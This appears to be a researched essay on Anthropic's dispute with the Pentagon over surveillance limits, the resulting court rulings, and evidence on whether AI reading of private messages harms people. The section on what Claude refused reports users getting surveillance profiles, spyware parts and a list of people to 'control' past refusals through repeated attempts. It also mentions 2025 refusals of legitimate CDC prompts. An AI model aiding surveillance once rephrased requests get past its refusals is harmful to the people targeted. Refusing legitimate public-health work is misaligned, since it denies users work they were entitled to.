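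The Anthropic column mostly follows the company's own description from September 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lets it adapt restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". A companion page, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, applies the surveillance ban to agents that track what people do online without telling them. (ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company terms, reports that a reorganised policy took effect on 12 November.)

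An earlier version of Anthropic's policy dealt with private messages more directly, banning the use of Claude to track a person's "communication without their consent", according to Gizmodo. Its article *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* also relays complaints from law enforcement agencies that the policy was stifling them.

Other companies have also relaxed their restrictions. In November 2024 Meta exempted US government agencies and their contractors from its ban on using its open-weight Llama models for military purposes and espionage. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

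### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysts to use Claude on foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the model would run weapons that kill without a human decision.

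That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that AI changes what is possible in surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

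On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

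Amodei refused on 26 February. A day later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

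Two rivals, OpenAI and xAI, accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI's current stated policy nevertheless forbids mass domestic surveillance, a position close to Anthropic's. But in an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

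### Two designations and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington. The company therefore had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could reach into deployed models through a back door, leaving only officials' distrust of the company. Lin also noted that the government was still discussing joint work on Mythos, and that the NSA had reportedly begun using it.

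The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court held the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes the hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no sign of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

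Rao's worry applies to every company's language models, as the government conceded in California. The worry is a reason to test models carefully, but a weak reason to exclude only one supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by late November. Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though Lin threw out the other designation.

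Neither court decided who should set the limits on surveillance. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still choose a supplier that sets no such limits.

### What counts as mass domestic surveillance

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already restricted the same uses. That is correct for the ban on "mass domestic surveillance" if the phrase means only surveillance that is already illegal. The ban restricts more than the term "all lawful uses" does only if it also covers large-scale surveillance that is legal.

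Data brokers sell records from phone apps and websites of where people go and what they look at. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Defense Department, told a senator that it bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant. It did not interpret *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's phone-location ruling, as covering data that is for sale. The NSA, also part of the Defense Department, later confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet use, though not the content of their messages.

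In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, make a similar argument in a brief about how broadly the department collects data.

Data brokers don't normally sell private messages, but their data can make an intercepted message far more revealing. Dana, the invented woman in Ohio, told her uncle that forty people would meet at the fountain on Saturday. A model given purchased location records could list the phones that were at the fountain that day and where each one was overnight.

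Foreign intelligence leaves another gap. The military's terms allowed analysts to use Claude on it, and Dana's message is foreign intelligence in the sense that the NSA collected it while targeting her uncle. An agency's lawyer and a critic could read the ban very differently:

| Use of the model | Lawyer's case that the ban doesn't apply | Critic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asking who is organising a protest, over messages collected under Section 702 | The targets are foreigners abroad | The model searches many Americans' messages |
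| Profiling a million Americans from purchased data | The agency bought the data legally and intercepted nothing | A million profiles are mass surveillance, whatever the source |
| Reading the public posts of 10,000 foreign students in the US | The posts are public and the writers aren't American | It is domestic, and it is on a large scale |
| Asking about one American at a time, a thousand times a day | No single question is "mass" | The total is |

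Small differences in wording also affect who is protected. Lin describes Anthropic's restriction as a ban on mass surveillance "of Americans", while *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, describes it as a ban on "mass domestic surveillance". OpenAI uses the latter phrase. A ban on surveillance of Americans would protect an American student in Paris but perhaps not a French student in Ohio, and a ban on domestic surveillance might do the reverse.

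A contract could close most of these gaps by defining how many people count as "mass", covering purchased data, and restricting what the model returns about Americans rather than how the agency got the data. Such terms would also forbid things agencies now do legally, which is presumably why the Pentagon would resist them.

### Who should set the limits

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the armed forces depend on its product. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

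There is a serious democratic argument against letting AI companies set these limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A company with different values might forbid something most voters want, such as tracking a foreign spy ring. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could phone for permission if it needed an exception, but an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for the company to call back.

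Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Declining to sell something for one purpose is an ordinary commercial choice, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. Amodei's reply would be weaker if all the leading companies adopted the same ban, because the government would then have no alternative supplier.

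The argument from democracy also supports "all lawful uses" less than it first appears to. Congress writes the law, but under that phrase the department's own lawyers decide what it permits, often in secret. The Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of *Carpenter* was one such decision, and voters had no say in it. The government would have a much stronger case if a statute set out how agencies may use language models on Americans' messages and purchased data.

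Company limits are a poor substitute for such a statute. The public can't see most contracts, the people under surveillance can't enforce the limits, and a company can give them up in negotiations, as Anthropic did with most of its own restrictions in 2025.

### What Claude refused

The military contract depends on trust, because Anthropic can't see how agencies use the model. On its own servers, Anthropic can see what users ask, and Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some idea of how well refusals work there:

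| User | Refused | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian security units | Explicit requests for profiles and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software |
| A hacker targeting people inside Iran | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of a spying program that recorded what people typed |
| The recruiter of Uyghurs' contacts in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Profiles and recruitment messages |
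| A Chinese police-academy student | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | After further attempts, guidance naming ten people to "control" |

In another of the Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Even explicit profiling often succeeded, as in the S2T pilot and the Chinese dossiers on religious figures.

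Requests for software are harder to judge because the purpose is seldom clear from the code. A program that collects records from three phone companies could serve a billing department or a secret police force. A tool that sorts messages by topic works the same way for a surveillance agency as for a shop's complaints desk. The model usually has no information about the institution behind the request, and a user who is refused can describe the job more innocently next time.

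Stricter refusals would stop more of this work, but they would also block some legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An agency faces the same trade-off when it sets a threshold for flagging messages and must balance missed messages against false alarms.

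The table can't show how often refusals work overall, because the company doesn't report the total number of surveillance requests. Anyone who gave up after the first refusal would not have been recorded as a case.

### Bans and open-weight models

Anthropic closed every account it connected to these operations, including 16 belonging to the two Iranian units. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for surveillance. Banned users can also try to open new accounts.

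A state can also switch to an open-weight model, which needs no account. Klein told Axios that some users had done so. Some licences restrict how people may use a model, but the maker can't easily check whether they comply, and DeepSeek has released several models under a licence with no such restrictions. The replacement doesn't need to be a top model, because none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

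A ban still causes trouble for an agency, which has to find suitable machines and people to run them, move its work over, and test whether the new model handles the same languages. A Chinese recruiter who speaks no Arabic would have to trust an unfamiliar model with Syrian dialect in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic also shares identifying details with other companies and the authorities, which may expose the rest of an operation. These problems are worse for a lone contractor than for an organisation like Unit 8200, which trained its own model after OpenAI turned it down.

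How much a ban prevents depends largely on when it comes. Anthropic closed the account linked to S2T while the system was still in its pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real people. In Mali, the platform was already running when the ban came.

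## Whether machine reading harms people whose messages no official sees

Mali's platform collects a whole country's calls and texts, and officers will presumably never look at most of them. In any system where a language model reads every message and passes on a small share, officials never see most people's messages. People disagree about whether the machine's reading alone harms those people.

### Posner's argument

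In December 2005, soon after the press revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants, Posner (2005), a federal appeals judge, defended the practice in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, an article in The Washington Post. He argued that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought computer sifting even protected people, since it kept most private data away from intelligence officers.

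On this view, people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. The philosopher Kevin Macnish defended a similar view in 2018 with the example of a diary left in a café. If a stranger looks after the diary and returns it unread, the owner has temporarily lost control of it but no privacy. Macnish still thinks mass collection can harm people, because taking control of their information puts them at risk, which he thinks can be worse than an actual breach of privacy.

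The diary is a good comparison for an archived recording, but a poor one for a message that a language model has processed. Posner's computers searched for names, addresses and phone numbers, but a language model can write the notes a human reader would have made. An officer who reads "nurse, works nights, lives near the brewery, arranging a gathering on Sunday" has learned most of what Mira told her cousin without opening any messages.

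Posner's argument therefore works for messages that a model reads and discards without keeping any record. It fails once an official reads the model's notes, and it can fail even if nobody reads them. If software labels Mira a possible strike organiser and the state hospital's computer then rejects her application for a permanent job, she is worse off even though no person has learned anything about her.

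### Would officials read fewer innocent messages?

Posner's point about keeping data away from officers has become stronger as the software has improved. If an agency is going to search everyone's messages for attack plans anyway, its officers should open fewer harmless messages when the detector is more accurate. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 50 relevant messages a day and 500,000 harmless ones. One that made a tenth as many mistakes would flag 50,000 harmless ones.

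This helps innocent people only if officers would otherwise have read everything the software flagged, and neither the FBI nor GCHQ ever kept up with what it collected. Suppose instead that officers have time for 1,000 flagged messages a day:

| | Weaker detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Relevant messages among the 1,000 that officers read | 0.1 | 1 |
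| Harmless messages among those 1,000 | 999.9 | 999 |

With the better detector, officers find ten times as many relevant messages but still read almost as many innocent ones as before. It would protect privacy only if someone reduced the number of messages that officers may open. An agency with time to spare might instead start looking for tax fraud or strike plans.

Posner said the government was entitled to the data only for protecting national security. But he also complained that an FBI official had called environmental and animal-rights militants the biggest terrorist threats in the United States, which shows how broadly officials can interpret that purpose. *Posner forgets himself* (2005), a reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, took the NSA's move from foreign to domestic spying as a sign that agencies tend to watch everyone because they can.

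Taipale (2004) proposed software that would let analysts look for suspicious behaviour in records with the names removed, and learn who someone was only under set rules, with an audit trail. This could work well for phone or bank records, but it would work less well for messages, because language models can often identify people from what they write even after software has masked the names.

### Power over people nobody has looked at yet

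The legal scholar Neil Richards thinks surveillance can harm people who never find out about it. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), he argues that information gives the watcher power to blackmail people, influence them and sort them into groups for different treatment.

His main example is Martin Luther King. The FBI tapped King's home phone from October 1963 to mid-1965 and admitted hiding microphones in his hotel and motel rooms 16 times, looking for material to "completely discredit" him. People did the listening, so the case isn't direct evidence against machine reading. But the FBI had to choose King first and then listen for almost two years. With an archive of everyone's messages, an official could decide that someone is a nuisance and immediately ask a model for the most embarrassing thing that person has written in the past five years. Everyone in the archive is exposed to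 this, including people no official has heard of yet.

Posner considered blackmail and intimidation the only valid reason to stop officers from reading the messages that computers select. He thought the danger was more remote than ever, because American government had "become a sieve" and the press would soon expose any misuse. That is some protection in a country with a free press, but it weakens the rest of his case. If news of the surveillance leaks, people learn that somebody may be monitoring them and may start to watch what they say, so a defender who relies on leaks to prevent blackmail can't also rely on secrecy to prevent self-censorship.

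An archive can also outlast the government that made it. Most former communist states in eastern Europe strictly regulate access to their old secret police files, mainly to prevent the blackmail of politicians. Richards cites research showing that people still use the files as political weapons. During the Second World War, the American, Canadian and German governments used census records to find people to send to internment or concentration camps, though the census had probably seemed harmless to those who answered it.

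Armies and police forces are also dangerous in the wrong hands, and most people accept them under legal control. So the argument from power is a strong reason to delete messages quickly and restrict searches, but a weak objection to a machine that keeps nothing.

Richards's other concern is *intellectual privacy*, the freedom to read, think and talk with confidants unobserved. He believes that without it people drift towards "the mainstream and the boring". Citron and Gray (2013), in *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, find this too narrow a basis for policy and propose limiting broad, indiscriminate surveillance itself. Their approach suits private messages better, because people write to each other about illness, money and family at least as much as about ideas.

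### Do people censor themselves?

A *chilling effect* occurs when fear of surveillance deters people from doing something lawful. The best-known study, *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), counted monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about mass surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Average monthly views fell by 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

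A decline that had already begun could produce the same averages. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the sudden drop between them. It was more than 30 percent for all 48 articles. The article on Hamas distorted the trends, because its readership had jumped during wars in Gaza in 2012 and 2014, so Penney repeated the analysis without it and added some comparisons:

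| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism-related, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Surveillance probably explains only part of the drop, since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 percent of its views that month. The security articles are an awkward comparison because their views fell 19 percent, not much less than the 26 percent for the terrorism articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the drops were 7 and 25 percent. The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker, because views of the terrorism articles kept declining after June 2013 only if the Hamas article is left out.

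Other studies of the same event found smaller or shorter effects. Penney reports that Marthews and Tucker found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and that Preibusch, who studied searches on Microsoft's Bing among other data, found changes that "faded quickly".

Experiments can isolate the cause better. Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, most participants supported or tolerated such surveillance. When reminded of it, these people were less willing to speak out if they thought they were in the minority, and more willing if they thought most people agreed with them. Fear of other people can have a similar effect without any reminder of surveillance.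 The Pew Research Center found that employees who thought their coworkers agreed with them were about three times more likely to say they would join a conversation about Snowden at work.

Two larger experiments appeared in 2026. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, asked 5,025 people in Kazakhstan about protests, sanctions and the war in Ukraine. Normally about 31 percent of answers were "prefer not to answer". A reminder that the state could see people's online activity raised this by 3.3 percentage points. The rise was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and only 0.9 points among the rest, who may already have been as cautious as they would get. A promise that encryption would protect the answers made no measurable difference, so an official assurance that only a machine reads people's messages may not work either.

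In the other experiment, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks. Each time, participants were randomly given either a version that mentioned data collection or one that didn't. After reading about data collection, people felt slightly less comfortable sharing opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. But the articles had raised their sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, so something else in the articles may have caused part of the effect. People who happened to receive more of the articles about data collection were not reliably more cautious.

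Some studies found no effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment with 500 Austrian students, in which teaching them about data collection did not change their behaviour. They also list a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, which found that a new national security law had no direct effect on what they expressed on Facebook. But *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study in which Hong Kong's Twitter users deleted old posts and restricted their accounts after such a law. Both Hong Kong findings could be right, since people may react differently on different platforms.

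### Private chat and artificial watchers

None of these studies observed private conversations. To measure self-censorship in them directly, researchers would have to read people's messages before and after warning them that someone might be reading, and volunteers for such a study would probably be less concerned about privacy than most people. It would also be hard to tell from the messages whether people had stopped discussing politics or now discussed it only in person.

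Surveys provide slightly more relevant evidence. In a 2015 Pew survey, cited in a news report reprinted by Strategic Study India (2016), 13 percent of Americans who had heard of the Snowden disclosures said they avoided certain terms online, and 14 percent said they were talking more in person instead of by phone. These answers are self-reported, and most respondents reported no such change.

The experiments in Switzerland and Kazakhstan also don't compare a human reader with an AI. The nearest evidence comes from workplaces. In experiments that Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published in 2024, people who thought an AI was monitoring their work felt less autonomy and complained more than people who thought a person was monitoring it. That is a reason to doubt that people mind monitoring less when a machine does it, but the participants knew the machine was evaluating them. Someone who believes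 software will ignore nearly everything they write may feel differently.

### What monitoring has achieved

In May 2013 two men murdered a British soldier, Lee Rigby, in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later reported that, five months before the murder, one of them had told an extremist abroad in an online exchange that he wanted to kill a soldier. The American company that carried the exchange found it only after the murder. The committee thought this information could have been decisive. A language model might well have flagged the exchange, but MI5 had already investigated both men, so a search limited to known suspects could also have found it if the company had cooperated.

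Official reviews of bulk collection have reached different conclusions because they examined different programmes. After the Snowden disclosures, American officials said that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 plots or other terrorist activities. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined one programme, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. The records had helped identify one unknown suspect, in the case of the $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

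Those records were metadata, so this finding doesn't show that reading content would be equally unhelpful. The board was far more positive about Section 702, which does collect content, but from chosen foreign targets. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi emailed him for help with explosives. The NSA found that message without having to search the whole population's email, and the FBI stopped Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway.

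The best official support for bulk interception comes from a 2016 British review led by David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. His team, which had security clearance, studied about 60 cases. He concluded that there was a proven operational case for bulk interception, and that the alternatives were often slower, riskier or less effective. Outsiders can't check most of the cases because they are secret. And the system he reviewed used selectors and complex searches, not a language model that interprets everyone's messages.

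Scanning for known child-abuse images has a clearer record, but it doesn't involve reading conversations. The public evidence for reading content is strongest where an agency had already identified someone to follow. Much less evidence suggests that reading everyone else's messages would have prevented attacks.

### Journalists, lawyers, minorities and opponents

A journalist's source can be in danger even if no official reads what the source said. A model could search stored messages for people who knew a previously unpublished detail in a news story, or compare the style of a leaked memo with everyone's writing. In 2014 Human Rights Watch and the ACLU interviewed dozens of American journalists and lawyers, and many of the journalists said that officials had become more reluctant to talk to them, even about unclassified matters. Prosecutions of leakers were also increasing, so surveillance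 may not have been the only cause. The Intercept (2016) reported that the writers' organisation PEN America had found that one in six writers had curbed their content.

Lawyers may be preparing a case against the same state that collects their messages. In 2015 the British government admitted that its agencies' rules for handling lawyers' confidential messages had been unlawful for five years. The admission came in a case brought by Libyans who were suing Britain over its part in sending them to Muammar Gaddafi's prisons. A summary of the other side's legal advice would be as useful to the state as the advice itself, so lawyers and their clients would not be protected if officials read only the summary.

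American prisoners face a similar problem. Records leaked in 2015 suggested that Securus, the phone company that later trained a language model on prison calls, had recorded at least 14,000 calls between prisoners and lawyers. Such monitoring can be hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and others because their claim that the government was monitoring them was "too speculative". Richards criticises the court for refusing to count the challengers' spending on avoiding interception as a harm.

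A language model can easily single out minorities by language, religion and place names. For years, New York's police had officers and informants listen to conversations in Muslim neighbourhoods. In 2012 a commander testified that this had produced no leads for a terrorism investigation since he took charge in 2006. After the press exposed the programme, Muslims told researchers that they avoided discussing politics in mosques and student groups. A language model could do this kind of listening in every neighbourhood at once, without informants.

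*Political opponents* have to organise before they are strong enough to act in public. Richards describes how Gaddafi's government captured phone and internet traffic with help from Western companies and used what it found to blackmail dissidents into silence. The government was willing to use violence but found blackmail easier.

Karpa points out that opposition is also harder to organise when people don't know one another's views. If a thousand people in a town each privately want a new mayor, but most have stopped saying so even to friends, each may think that hardly anyone else wants one. The few who still speak freely then have fewer allies than they otherwise would, even if no official ever reads their messages.
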